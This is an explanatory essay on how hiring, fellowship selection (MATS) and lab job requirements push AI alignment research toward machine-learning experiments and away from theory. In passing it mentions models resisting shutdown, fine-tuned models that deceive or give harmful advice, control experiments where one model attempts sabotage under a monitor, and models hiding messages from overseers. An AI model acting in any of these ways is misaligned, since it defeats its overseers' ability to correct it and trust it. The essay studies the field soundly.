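# How hiring and career incentives steer AI alignment research toward machine-learning experiments

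## Alignment agendas, the skills they need and who works on them

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Human values are complex and depend on context, and nobody has fully written them down. A powerful system that pursues a slightly wrong version of them could do enormous damage. The mistake might also be hard to correct, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown or modification that would keep it from achieving that goal. Both difficulties appear in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), which is based on a list by the researcher David Dalrymple. It presents them as core problems on one particular view of the field, and other researchers would draw up a different list.

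People in the field divide alignment work into agendas, which are research programmes that each have their own problem, methods and idea of how success would reduce risk. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series, covers about 70 of them. Most paid posts across these agendas are for people who can run experiments on machine-learning models. This may be because experiments attract people by producing results, or because hiring, publication and pay favour experimental skill for reasons that have little to do with reducing risk. Both explanations could be partly right, and telling them apart requires some idea of what the work involves.

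### Three kinds of research

Empirical alignment research consists mainly of training, testing or inspecting machine-learning models. Jan Betley and colleagues started one recent line of this research, on emergent misalignment, by studying fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. They found that a large language model fine-tuned on a single narrow antisocial task can start to misbehave in many other situations. It may deceive, give harmful advice or express extremist sympathies, though nobody trained it to do so.

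In an experiment of this sort, the researcher typically assembles the narrow training examples, fine-tunes the model on them, asks it unrelated questions and scores the answers. She then repeats the run with harmless examples to check that fine-tuning itself is not the cause. She needs to program well, keep a training run from failing, have enough computing power and know enough statistics to tell an effect from noise. The work also divides easily among many people, since anyone with a model and a new dataset can try a variation. Arb Research lists 17 outputs on the topic from about a year, including work from OpenAI, and estimates that between 10 and 50 people work on it.

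Theoretical alignment research mainly produces definitions, proofs or formal models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit with about four researchers, works on what it calls heuristic explanations, which are formal accounts of why a neural network behaves as it does. Such an account could be used to predict when an unusual input will set off extreme behaviour, which testing on sampled inputs can easily miss. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a tester who samples a million inputs will see no catastrophe with probability (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 99.9%, so she learns almost nothing about the risk. ARC's researchers want a method that predicts a network's outputs by reasoning, with a guarantee that the predictions are at least as accurate as estimates from sampling.

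A researcher could contribute to this without ever training a network. She would need probability theory, some computational complexity theory, and the temperament to spend months on a proof that may not work out. Much the same is true of agent foundations, which is theoretical research on what agents, goals and reasoning are. Its best-known home was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), until MIRI closed its technical research in 2024. Some theoretical work is closer to current systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asks for theoretical work on how training shapes a network, including which choices of optimiser or architecture push it towards helpful behaviour and which towards deception.

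Conceptual alignment research uses argument to clarify problems, threat models and plans before formal or experimental work begins. One example is Steven Byrnes's writing on "brain-like" artificial general intelligence. Byrnes expects future systems to learn by some yet-to-be-invented variation on a known family of reinforcement-learning methods, and he thinks the human brain does something similar. So he asks which hardwired circuits give people their social and moral instincts, and whether designers could adapt some of them for machines. He produces mostly essays, including one arguing that a proposal called "The Era of Experience" leaves the technical alignment problem unsolved. The work requires wide reading in neuroscience, a firm grasp of reinforcement learning, and skill at building an argument and then attacking it. Employers have to judge such a researcher by reading the essays,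 because there are no test scores or proofs to check.

The three kinds describe activities, and one person may do more than one of them. Work of one kind also informs the others. AI control, for instance, rests on the conceptual question of whether developers can safely get useful work out of early powerful systems even if those systems are misaligned and actively trying to subvert safety measures. Answering that question takes experimenters. The 22 outputs that Arb Research lists under control include both simulated settings in which one model attempts sabotage while another watches for it and written sketches of what a convincing safety argument would look like. An agenda may therefore need a few people doing one kind of work before it can use many people doing another.

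### Where a career can change what gets studied

Selection begins when people decide whether to apply. A mathematician who reads ten advertisements asking for Python and experience with large models may conclude that the field has no use for her and not apply, in which case rejection statistics won't include her. Programmes and employers then select among the people who do apply, using the tests they have. A timed coding task is quick to set and mark, while judging a half-formed theoretical idea can take an expert an afternoon.

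Three months of training in interpretability (research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations) also makes someone a better experimenter and gives them an experimenter's contacts and references, whatever they thought of the field when they started. Their publications affect who hires them next, and some kinds of work are easier to turn into papers than others. Promotion determines who supervises, and supervisors tend to recruit for the problems they know. When two people leave, an agenda with a hundred staff can carry on as before, but one with five may end.

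Employers may have limited control over what researchers work on after hiring them. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". He may be exaggerating, but if he is even partly right, hiring matters more, because that is when an organisation settles what its staff will want to study.

Small differences at these points compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one applicant in five is a theorist, and that a theorist is 80% as likely as an experimenter to get through each of the five later points (selection, training, publication, promotion and staying on). The ratio of theorists to experimenters falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.08, so theorists make up less than 8% of those who remain. This can happen even if nobody involved thinks theory is worthless. But the calculation doesn't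 show whether the filtering is good or bad. If theorists get through less often because their agendas aren't leading to progress, the drop from 20% to about 8% is desirable.

### Tilt, and the missing baseline

Tilt is a shift in who works on what that comes from hiring and career incentives rather than from a judgement about which agenda is most useful. A large majority of experimenters is not enough to show tilt. Two fields could each have 95 experimenters and 5 theorists for different reasons. In the first, researchers and funders have studied both kinds of work closely and concluded that experiments on present models are the better way to learn about future ones. In the second, they would much prefer to have 30 theorists, but employers hire with coding tests because these are easy to mark, and most of the theorists have retrained. Only the second field is tilted, although the headcounts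 are the same.

The line between incentives and judgements is not perfectly sharp, since an incentive can reflect a judgement. A lab may pay experimenters well because its managers believe that experiments reduce risk. One rough test is whether the incentive would survive if the managers changed their minds. If they came to think theory more useful, but experimenters' pay stayed high because the same skills help to build products, then the judgement about risk had not set the pay. Evidence that incentives tilt research has to bear on whether they would persist in this way. Such evidence would include researchers who rate one agenda highest but work on another because it has jobs, and selection tests that screen out the same people whatever agenda they propose to work on.

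Researchers don't agree on the right mix of alignment research, because the best allocation depends on how hard alignment is, and they disagree enormously about that. Arb Research tags many agendas with a "target case", adapting a scheme by the researcher Richard Ngo. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reaches its answers, and the model would find it hard to deceive its trainers on the first attempt. In the worst case, power-seeking is widespread, and models deceive without practice and hide messages in their outputs. Someone who expects the optimistic case has little reason to fund proofs about agents that rewrite themselves, while someone who expects the worst case may fear that experiments on today's models will stop being informative just when it matters.

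Even if researchers agreed on how difficult alignment is, that would not determine what share of them should work on each agenda. Arb's reviewers put control and the reverse engineering of neural networks, both heavily experimental, in the same worst-case group as the theory of self-modifying agents. The importance of a problem also doesn't determine how many people it needs. In the comments under McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a census of the field, one contributor estimated that the Apollo programme took the equivalent of about 400,000 people working full-time, and the law of universal gravitation took one. A theoretical agenda might need two more people or two hundred, or it might need an idea that more hiring won't supply. Results can't yet show which allocation is right, because many of the agendas are meant for systems more capable than any that exist.

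### McAleese's census

McAleese listed the organisations he knew of in technical AI safety, a somewhat wider field than alignment, and gave each a founding year, a single category and an estimate of its staff. To estimate staff, he looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". He estimates 604 active FTEs in 2025, compared with about 300 in the estimate he made in 2022. He puts non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, at roughly another 500. Adding up the rows of his table by category gives the following.

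| Category | Active FTEs | Share of 604 | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% | Google DeepMind 30, Apart Research 30 |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% | Anthropic 40, Goodfire 29 |
| Evaluations of models | 100 | 17% | AISI 50, METR 31 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% | OpenAI 15, three academic groups with 10 each |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% | David Krueger's group 15 |
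| AI security | 21 | 3% | Palisade Research 6, Realm Labs 6 |
| Agent foundations and ARC | 12 | 2% | Dovetail Research 5, ARC 4 |
| Everything else | 48 | 8% | Redwood Research 10 |

The four largest categories account for 82% of the staff and are overwhelmingly empirical. McAleese describes the miscellaneous category as mostly empirical work that does not fit elsewhere. He lists language-model safety among the top three in his text, but evaluations rank above it in his table.

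By a narrow count, 12 people, or 2%, work on theory. They are at ARC (4) and three agent-foundations groups, Dovetail (5), CORAL (2) and Orthogonal (1). A broader count also includes Timaeus (8) and Simplex (2), which use ideas from mathematics and physics to study trained networks, and the interdisciplinary groups PIBBSS and ACS (5 each), for a total of 32, or about 5%. The broader count is probably too high, since Timaeus and Simplex also work with real models and McAleese classifies both as interpretability groups.

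Every entry in the table behind these percentages is a guess, so it hardly matters that the rows add up to 629 FTEs, including 25 at three organisations that have closed, while the stated total is 645. Undercounting at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, matters more. McAleese gives Google DeepMind 30 people, but a reader replied that its safety team had more than 40. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's published plan, alone lists 30 names on its title page, though some are senior figures who also do other work. McAleese accepts that he may have set the labs too low and that his method misses staff who work on safety part of the time. Another reader noticed that his estimates for past years keep rising as he finds more people, and suspected that the present total is short by 50 to 100%.

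If most of the people missing from the count are at the labs, theory's true share is smaller than 2%. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of models by the labs' post-training teams. Whether that is alignment research or product development is disputed. Adding 500 people to the total, ignoring any overlap, lowers the theorists' share to about 1% on the narrow count and 3% on the generous one.

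The table also has errors that undercount theory. Because each organisation gets one category, all 50 people at AISI count as evaluators, although Arb Research credits the institute with an agenda on mathematical guarantees that occupies 5 to 10 people. Counting those people as theorists would raise the generous count to 6 or 7%. The table also consists mostly of organisations, so it can miss theorists, who often work alone. John Wentworth and Abram Demski, whose names recur in Arb's theory entries, have no row. And in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese seems to concede that he had never come across several organisations a reader listed. Still, the errors would have to be very large to change the picture. Even if the number of theorists were triple the 12 counted and all other numbers stayed the same, theory would make up just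 under 6% of the total.

Arb's survey offers a partial check because its reviewers estimated staff by agenda, not by organisation. Their ranges for eight theoretical agendas, from self-modifying agents to Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning, add up to between 14 and 73 people, excluding the entry on agent foundations. The upper figure is surely too high, since most of the ranges are 1 to 10 and some researchers appear under several headings. Even so, it is lower than the bottom of the range for a single empirical agenda, reverse engineering networks, which is 100 to 200 people.

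The survey also labels agendas by research approach (engineering, behavioural, cognitive, and mathematical or philosophical), but counting these labels would not give the share of theory. The "cognitive" label, which means understanding the algorithms inside a system, covers both the theory of self-modifying agents, where people write proofs, and Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry about people who probe trained models. The survey's compilers also acknowledge on their *Methodology* page that they mostly capture work that somebody could already write up as a paper. Early-stage conceptual research is therefore the most likely to be missed, and McAleese has no category for it.

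In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of staffing at the AI companies and wrote that the people focused on safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". That suggests a few hundred people, the same order of magnitude as McAleese's total. Olson is worried about the imbalance between safety work and the effort to make models more powerful, and her column doesn't address the division between theory and experiment.

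The census cannot show whether theory's share of the field has shrunk, because McAleese assigns each organisation its present headcount, or its last one, for every year since its founding. DeepMind thus has 30 safety researchers in 2010, and MIRI has 10 in every year from 2000 until 2024. In 2005 the only organisations counted are MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, with 10 researchers each, so agent foundations makes up half the field. Its share in the census then falls to a fifth in 2010 and 2% today, mostly because of which organisations were founded first.

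## MATS: how the largest training programme picks researchers

Many junior researchers came to their agendas through MATS, a fellowship programme in Berkeley and London. MATS pairs each fellow with a mentor, usually an established researcher at a frontier lab or a nonprofit, for ten to twelve weeks of work on the mentor's agenda. It also provides a stipend, computing, housing and meals. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that 80% of 446 past fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety. That is about 357 people, and McAleese counted only 604 technical staff in the whole field. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since some alumni work in governance and McAleese missed people. Even so, a programme of this size could shift the field's mix of research just by preferring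 one kind of applicant.

MATS began as a pilot with five participants, including Kidd. In summer 2022, its first open round, it accepted a third of applicants. By summer 2026 it had about 2,200 applications for roughly 120 places. In 2024 the initials still stood for "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", but they now stand for "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security". The new name omits theory, though the programme still has a theory track.

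### From application form to offer

Applicants for the winter 2027 cohort start with a general form. According to MATS, they describe their background, name two references, answer written questions and sit a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. They also pick one or more of seven tracks, which include empirical research, theory, and policy and governance. Those who get through and chose the empirical track take one or two standardised assessments of technical implementation and research taste, which is the ability to choose promising questions and drop unpromising ones. The coding assessment alone takes three to five hours. Applicants to the other six tracks skip these assessments and go straight to choosing "streams", each of which is one or more mentors with a shared agenda. Mentors then read the applications, often interview people or set their own work tests,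 and rank the applicants they want.

A mathematician who applies only for theory therefore does not take the coding test. MATS also welcomes technical researchers with no machine-learning experience in its call for applications, if they can show strong reasoning and research potential. So who the current process screens out depends on the agenda they propose to work on. Screening out the same people for every agenda would have been one sign of a tilt toward machine-learning experiments.

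In earlier cohorts, mentors ran most of the selection. MATS reviewed CVs and, for some streams, used CodeSignal, a commercial timed programming test, but mentors could replace both with their own task. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, asks applicants to spend ten hours on a small interpretability project and present what they find, with AI tools allowed. Kidd likes such tasks best because they are closest to the research itself. They suit theoretical work less well, because in ten hours a good applicant can find something odd inside a trained network but probably can't prove anything interesting about agents. Theory mentors therefore have to judge applicants by other means.

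Kidd said that 4 or 5% of the people who filled in the first form for a recent cohort got a place. About 7% of those who completed applications to particular mentors got one, compared with perhaps 2% at Anthropic's fellowship.

More detail exists for summer 2026, when MATS first reviewed applications centrally. It comes from *MATS Fellow Selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data. The analysis looks like an internal document, but nothing on it confirms who wrote it, and its commentary sometimes contradicts its own tables. A language model graded each application to the empirical track, and roughly the top 600 went forward to the mentors. The score was

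0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills,

where technical execution was half machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Mathematics thus counted for 7% of the total and the two kinds of engineering for 28%. MATS also multiplied the research mark by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in an area adjacent to the streams she wanted, and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one.

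Suppose two applicants are marked out of ten, using invented numbers. A mathematician gets 9 for research in a distant field, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 4 for software, 10 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills, for a total of 5.2. A machine-learning graduate gets 6 for research in a directly relevant area, 8 for machine-learning engineering, 8 for software, 5 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills, for a total of 6.6.

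That order may be right for someone who is going to run experiments. But the mentors' preferences were a little different, according to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, a chapter of the analysis. Interpretability mentors gave mathematics a lot of weight. Across the empirical track, applicants with higher marks for machine-learning engineering were no more likely to get onto a mentor's list, holding their other marks fixed. The central formula may therefore have favoured engineers more than the mentors did. The mismatch was small, since reweighting the formula to fit the mentors' choices improved its predictions by less than the margin of error.

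The evidence on MATS's use of the CodeSignal test is less favourable. Another chapter, *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, covers the three cohorts before summer 2026. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected applicant, the accepted one had the higher score 70 to 78% of the time. But among those accepted, scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. The rank correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 1 would mean that the test ranked the fellows exactly as the mentors did.

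Coding skill may still be useful, because these correlations leave out everyone MATS rejected. Applicants with poor scores presumably got in only if they had other strengths, such as a strong publication record, and that alone can remove a correlation that exists among all applicants. The samples were also small (57 to 71 fellows), and the mentors' ratings were crude. Mentors rated each fellow on four qualities, but the four ratings mostly reflected one overall impression. Still, nobody has shown that the test picks better researchers, and without such evidence much of its appeal is that it is cheap to mark.

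MATS has also started to test for research taste. About 394 of the roughly 600 empirical applicants in the last stage for summer 2026 took the research-taste test, and it predicted mentors' rankings about as well as the main score did. It may be that no test predicts mentors' judgements very well. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that everything on the application form together explained between 8 and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort.

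About 75% of fellows stay on for an extension of six months or more. Kidd's figure of 80% in permanent AI safety work includes independent researchers who live on grants, and MATS now gives 75% for alumni from before 2026. These figures are little help in judging what the programme adds, because it looks for people who would probably do well anyway. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS wrote that picking applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" was more reliable than training even a fast learner from scratch. The placement figures also aren't broken down by agenda, so we can't tell from them whether theorists have more trouble finding work afterwards.

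### Who chooses the mentors

Fellows work on their mentors' agendas, so the choice of mentors largely determines what MATS researches. Kidd chose the second cohort's mentors himself, mostly people whose writing had influenced him or who spent time in the same Berkeley office. In February 2026 he told the podcast Into AI Safety that this had come to seem a very arbitrary way to decide the future of the field.

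He replaced it with a committee of 20 to 40 leading researchers, strategists and heads of organisations, who rate the people applying to be mentors. For summer 2026, about 30 members reviewed 275 applicants. MATS accepted the top 10% outright, rejected the bottom 40%, and made its own choice among the rest. For returning mentors, it looked at ratings from its staff and from the fellows they had supervised. It also kept some places for research agendas it thought deserved a boost. Overall, it accepted about 20% of applicants, or about 55 people, roughly half of them from the middle group.

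Kidd modelled the committee on the experts whom MATS's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), would consult. When his interviewer asked whether MATS was choosing mentors to suit its funding, Kidd said it was not. He said that Coefficient Giving now trusts the process and that MATS doesn't consult it about mentors, but that some other funders have been choosier about the research they support.

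Even without pressure from funders, a committee of successful researchers may favour the kind of work that made them successful. The committee has tended to give governance mentors low ratings despite including many governance researchers, which counts against this. Kidd thinks it may be biased in other ways, and gives this as one reason for keeping places for diversity. But if the committee rates experimental agendas highly because it expects them to reduce risk, it is judging their usefulness, and the result would not be tilt even if that judgement were biased or wrong.

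In the January interview, Kidd described the resulting mix as about 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% agency, 10% governance and 9% security. (The figures are rounded and add up to 102%.) The first three are mainly experimental and make up about 70%. "Agency" includes theoretical work on agent foundations, but also cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems interact with each other and with people, and research on whether AI systems could be sentient. Some theory is counted under interpretability instead, where the mentors include people from Timaeus and Simplex. If half of the agency group were theorists, they would make up 6% of the programme, slightly more than theory's share of the field on the broader count from McAleese's census. So theory's share doesn't seem to be smaller at MATS than in the field overall.

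MATS has since regrouped its streams by kind of work. The chapter *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for summer 2026 by the tracks applicants ticked on the form. They could tick several, so some are counted in more than one row.

| Track ticked | Applied | Reached mentor review | On a mentor's list | Offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 |
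| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 |

Theory was among the choices of 31% of applicants and 29% of the people who got offers (36 of 126). Only 19 of the 126 had not chosen the empirical track, so at least 17 of the 36 had chosen both. At most 19 people, or 15% of the cohort, had applied for theory without also applying to do experiments.

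The waiting list held the 63 people whom mentors had ranked but who got no offer, and 39 of them had ticked theory. Among applicants ranked by a mentor, 73% of those who had ticked the empirical track got an offer, compared with 48% of those who had ticked theory. The theory streams may have had more good applicants than places, which would mean a shortage of theory mentors, or of room for them. But mentors may instead have ranked the theory applicants lower, and the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

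In the comments under his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd described "an increasing pivot from more theoretical to empirical" mentors and agendas at MATS. He agreed with a critic that more and more mentors care mainly about how well fellows carry out research, generally in machine learning, rather than how much they know about AI safety strategy, and he thinks this is a good thing. The critic, an experienced grant evaluator, thought MATS was following the money. On this view, organisations that just want to hire machine-learning researchers have the most resources, and they attract the most applicants because their jobs are among the best paid and most prestigious in the world.

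The critic also claimed that half of recent fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd said this was wrong. Someone who had attended both the fourth and the eighth cohorts thought it "sadly somewhat true" of some fellows, but said most were very concerned. In all three cohorts with data, fellows with higher CodeSignal scores got slightly lower ratings for commitment to the mission. That fits the critic's worry, but the data leave out rejected applicants, which could produce the same pattern.

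Kidd argued that fellows were improving partly because mentors' ratings of them had, he said, consistently risen. The 2026 analysis contradicts him, with average ratings between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of the four cohorts before summer 2026. Those averages combine technical skill with knowledge and motivation, so technical ratings could have risen while others fell.

Another commenter, Jeremy, wrote that MATS had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors focused on the real problems of alignment. Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors and called it a tough decision. He said the committee had included experts in the two mentors' field and that past fellows' feedback had also counted. He added that one of the two had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research trainee. Jeremy confirmed that he meant these two and said he didn't know the details. He also called MATS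 the most impressively well-run organisation he had come across.

His remaining complaint was that MATS defers to a committee on which research matters. He thinks most of the field has its priorities wrong and that MATS should do better. He is right that if a committee of established researchers misjudges which agendas matter, MATS passes the mistake on to every new cohort. But that would be an error of judgement, which better incentives wouldn't fix.

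### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

MATS also adjusts its intake to what employers want. In winter and spring 2024, yams and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They sorted the talent interviewees described into three types. Connectors link theoretical arguments to experiments and start new agendas. Paul Christiano, who has written influentially on how AI might develop, is one of their examples. Iterators, such as Nanda, advance agendas by running many experiments quickly and learning from each. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to contribute to it, but are best at managing people and projects.

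Safety teams at frontier labs most wanted iterators, because they had a large backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators most. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff had run short of managers and most wanted amplifiers. Few organisations of any size were looking for connectors. Most small organisations form around one connector's ideas, and a second connector with different ideas is little use to them. One interviewee complained of "idea guys" who "don't actually have very good ideas". Funders of independent researchers likewise preferred more proposals on a few promising directions to many new agendas. Academics also wanted iterators most, although they rated connectors more highly than the labs or small organisations did.

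None of the three types is a pure theorist. Most connectors, as yams and colleagues define them, can design and run experiments. The researchers favour theoretical work strongly grounded in experiment, and they note that the job market offered few opportunities for other kinds of theory. Low demand for connectors therefore doesn't show low demand for pure theorists, which the interviews hardly measured.

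The study advised MATS to weight its intake toward iterators, because they are comparatively easy to identify, train and place in useful roles. Of two postdocs who have spent the same time in academia, the one with many more papers of the same quality is the better iterator. Recognising a good connector usually takes several experts and weeks of conversation. A capable engineer with a problem to solve and a community around her can become a useful iterator fairly quickly, while a connector may read and argue for a long time before producing anything.

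These reasons are mostly about saving time and effort. A ten-week programme that is short of experts has to consider both, and if the same effort produces five useful iterators or one doubtful connector, the iterators may well be the better choice. But iterators would still be easier to spot even if everyone came to believe that the field badly needed new agendas. Because the preference for iterators would survive that change of mind, it tilts research toward experiments, even if it is also sensible.

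A reader of the study objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The head of a small organisation can truthfully answer "none", even though the organisation wouldn't exist without a connector. A co-author replied that the study had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need. A co-author also told another reader that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers and one or two connectors. That makes connectors 2 or 3% of the people wanted, but the other 60 may depend on them for something to work on.

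That reader had pointed out that an agenda with 100 people already gains less from each new recruit. The author answered that each agenda could probably absorb more than 100 iterators if it had enough managers and money. That may be true of the agendas whose leaders MATS interviewed, but it doesn't help us compare those agendas with ones that nobody has started.

The preference for iterators hasn't kept connectors out. Kidd names two alumni of this type, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Paul Riechers of Simplex, and thinks there are probably dozens more. In his exchange with the critic, he said that connectors seemed to make up a falling fraction of each cohort, but that their number had generally risen as the programme grew. For starting new agendas, the number matters more than the fraction. It is hard to know how much this shows, however, because Kidd's examples are people who succeeded,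 and nobody has counted the potential founders whom MATS turned away.

### Too few supervisors

In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, which published the results as an update to its 2024 study. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study". Neither report gives a full count of who held which view, and because the 2024 interviews were anonymous, a reader can't tell whose needs they reflect. This matters when employers' needs differ. For example, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented under the 2024 study that the team's most important open role was for a manager, not an iterator. MATS also supplies staff to the employers it interviewed for both reports, so they had some reason to describe the recruits they would like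 it to send.

Employers in the second study still strongly preferred iterators, but a lack of people to supervise them held back many technical organisations. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well, so organisations with money to hire were looking for people who needed almost no supervision. A few large organisations had room to train more people but faced internal limits on headcount. Kidd believed that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports.

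Because supervision is so scarce, employers have much to lose from a bad hire. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague with an established reputation, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Even a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish a researcher who can work independently from one who does well only under close supervision. Some organisations suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people, though less research would get done.

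Reliance on trusted references could push the field toward experiments even if nobody compares research agendas. Suppose a mathematician has a superb reference from a professor of probability whom nobody in AI safety knows. To get a reference that employers can interpret, she has to work with an established safety researcher. Most of these researchers run experiments, so after three months her new reference will probably describe her as an experimenter. The 2026 analysis of admissions data supports part of this account, since it found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was the strongest type for getting onto a mentor's list. But an experimenter from outside the field has the same trouble, so relying on trusted references favours experiments only because most insiders run them.

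In the second study, MATS reports strong demand for iterators but adds that producing people who set research agendas may be worth more to the field than producing more people to work on existing ones. It doesn't argue the point at length, and many agenda-setters would be experimenters. Still, a programme that trains people mainly for the available jobs, while suspecting that other people would be more valuable, is following hiring demand rather than its own judgement.

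Most of the technical organisations interviewed expected this to change within two years, with connectors becoming more valuable as AI systems took over more of the everyday experimental work. By the time of these interviews, "connector" had changed from meaning someone who bridges theory and experiment to someone who can "create entirely new research paradigms", so the two studies don't measure quite the same demand. A reader who asked how well the 2024 findings had held up was told that MATS hadn't formally checked, but that the three types still seemed sound. According to the same reply, labs now wanted something closer to a mixture of connector and iterator, or at least iterators with extremely good research taste.

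Forecasts from within MATS differ. A few weeks later, Kidd predicted that amplifiers would be the most wanted type within a year or two. MATS's Autumn 2026 cohort was the first with a track for founding organisations and building the field. Interviewees' predictions in 2024 had shown no consistent pattern. In the January interview, Kidd advised iterators to learn to manage people and AI systems, but said that for now "you are still the main thing everyone wants to hire".

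## What Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI ask of applicants

When MATS interviewed employers in 2024, the safety teams at frontier labs most wanted iterators, who advance a research agenda by running many experiments. A lab could recruit them from machine-learning PhD programmes, where students learn to run experiments, or it could ignore degrees and test for the skill directly. A theorist's doctorate in mathematics won't help her much if labs want evidence that she can train a model.

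### Google DeepMind since 2022

In 2022 DeepMind was recruiting for two alignment teams. The Scalable Alignment Team tried to make the most promising methods work on the strongest models available. The Alignment Team ran many small projects and used abstract arguments to judge whether a technique could plausibly work on much more capable systems. This was faster than testing everything on large models, though DeepMind acknowledged that it gave less useful feedback from reality. Three of the seven current projects the team described were mainly conceptual. In one, researchers compared ways of dividing up the alignment problem to see which would best guide future work.

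DeepMind expected research scientists to have a record of papers. They didn't need a PhD if they had comparable research skill, but the company didn't expect to see such candidates. Its rough test for research engineers was whether they could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. It also advertised for cognitive scientists, who needed no machine-learning experience. They would design experiments on people, because the Scalable Alignment Team's methods relied on human judges, who can miss errors in a model's output.

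DeepMind left more room for theory in an undated advertisement, *Research Scientist, Alignment*. It probably dates from around the same time, since in both places DeepMind defined an alignment failure as a system knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The new scientist would do "empirical, conceptual, or theoretical research", and relevant expertise included the foundations of agent models. DeepMind required only a PhD in a technical field or equivalent practical experience, though the recruitment site that reposted the advertisement also lists a minimum of two years' experience. DeepMind's preferred subjects included mathematics and physics, and a mathematician who had never trained a neural network could have met the requirements on paper.

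By February 2025 DeepMind had a single AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment Team, which planned to focus on engineers in its first batch of hiring and then split later hires more evenly between engineers and scientists. Candidates still had to reason about conceptual questions. An interviewer might ask, for example, whether an AI assistant that learned about its training process would try to manipulate that process. DeepMind said this question had no correct answer and that it wanted to see how people thought about something confusing.

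Rohin Shah, who leads the team, said he thought a lot of fairly obvious work would make AI significantly safer if people saw the need for it in time and did it well. He also wanted the team to do what a frontier lab can do better than anyone else. That meant research DeepMind would eventually build into its own systems, and research that needed huge amounts of computing, the weights of the best models or confidential knowledge. Shah had once thought the team should work on whatever seemed most important, but he changed his mind because the difference in importance didn't seem large enough to outweigh the benefits of specialising.

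On Shah's reasoning, a lab has reason to hire experimenters even if theory is just as valuable, because people elsewhere can work on a proof about idealised agents without a frontier model's weights or thousands of chips. When staff wanted to do important work that didn't need the lab, he tended to suggest an outside collaboration or mentoring through MATS. About ten members of his team had supervised some 50 outside researchers in the previous year, and those researchers had produced about 25 papers.

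The division of labour works only if someone outside the labs employs the theorists, and on a narrow count of McAleese's census the whole field has only about a dozen. Shah was judging where his own staff could do the most good, so his policy isn't an example of the tilt toward experiments. But if every lab reasons this way and nobody else has the money to hire theorists, the field could end up with fewer of them than anyone thinks it should have.

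Hiring also shaped DeepMind's agenda indirectly. Shah generally let people choose their own projects if they convinced him that the work could reduce risk and found enough collaborators to sustain it. A theorist on a team of experimenters might convince Shah but still struggle to find collaborators.

Neel Nanda's group within the team offered less freedom. In 2025 it wanted people to make DeepMind's deployed models safer with techniques that use a model's internal computations. The ideal candidate had machine-learning engineering experience and had done some interpretability research on language models. DeepMind warned that the job probably wouldn't suit someone who strongly valued autonomy and had idiosyncratic opinions about what to research. That description would fit many connectors, the researchers who start new agendas.

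The team was recruiting again by the summer of 2026. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) write that they want "no one 'type'" of applicant, and they don't mention PhDs. Some roles depend mostly on engineering, and researchers also have to be "a fairly skilled engineer". They care about how productive a person is with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. They allow agents in every engineering interview and expect most people who choose not to use them to fail. They don't set the timed algorithm puzzles that many technology companies use.

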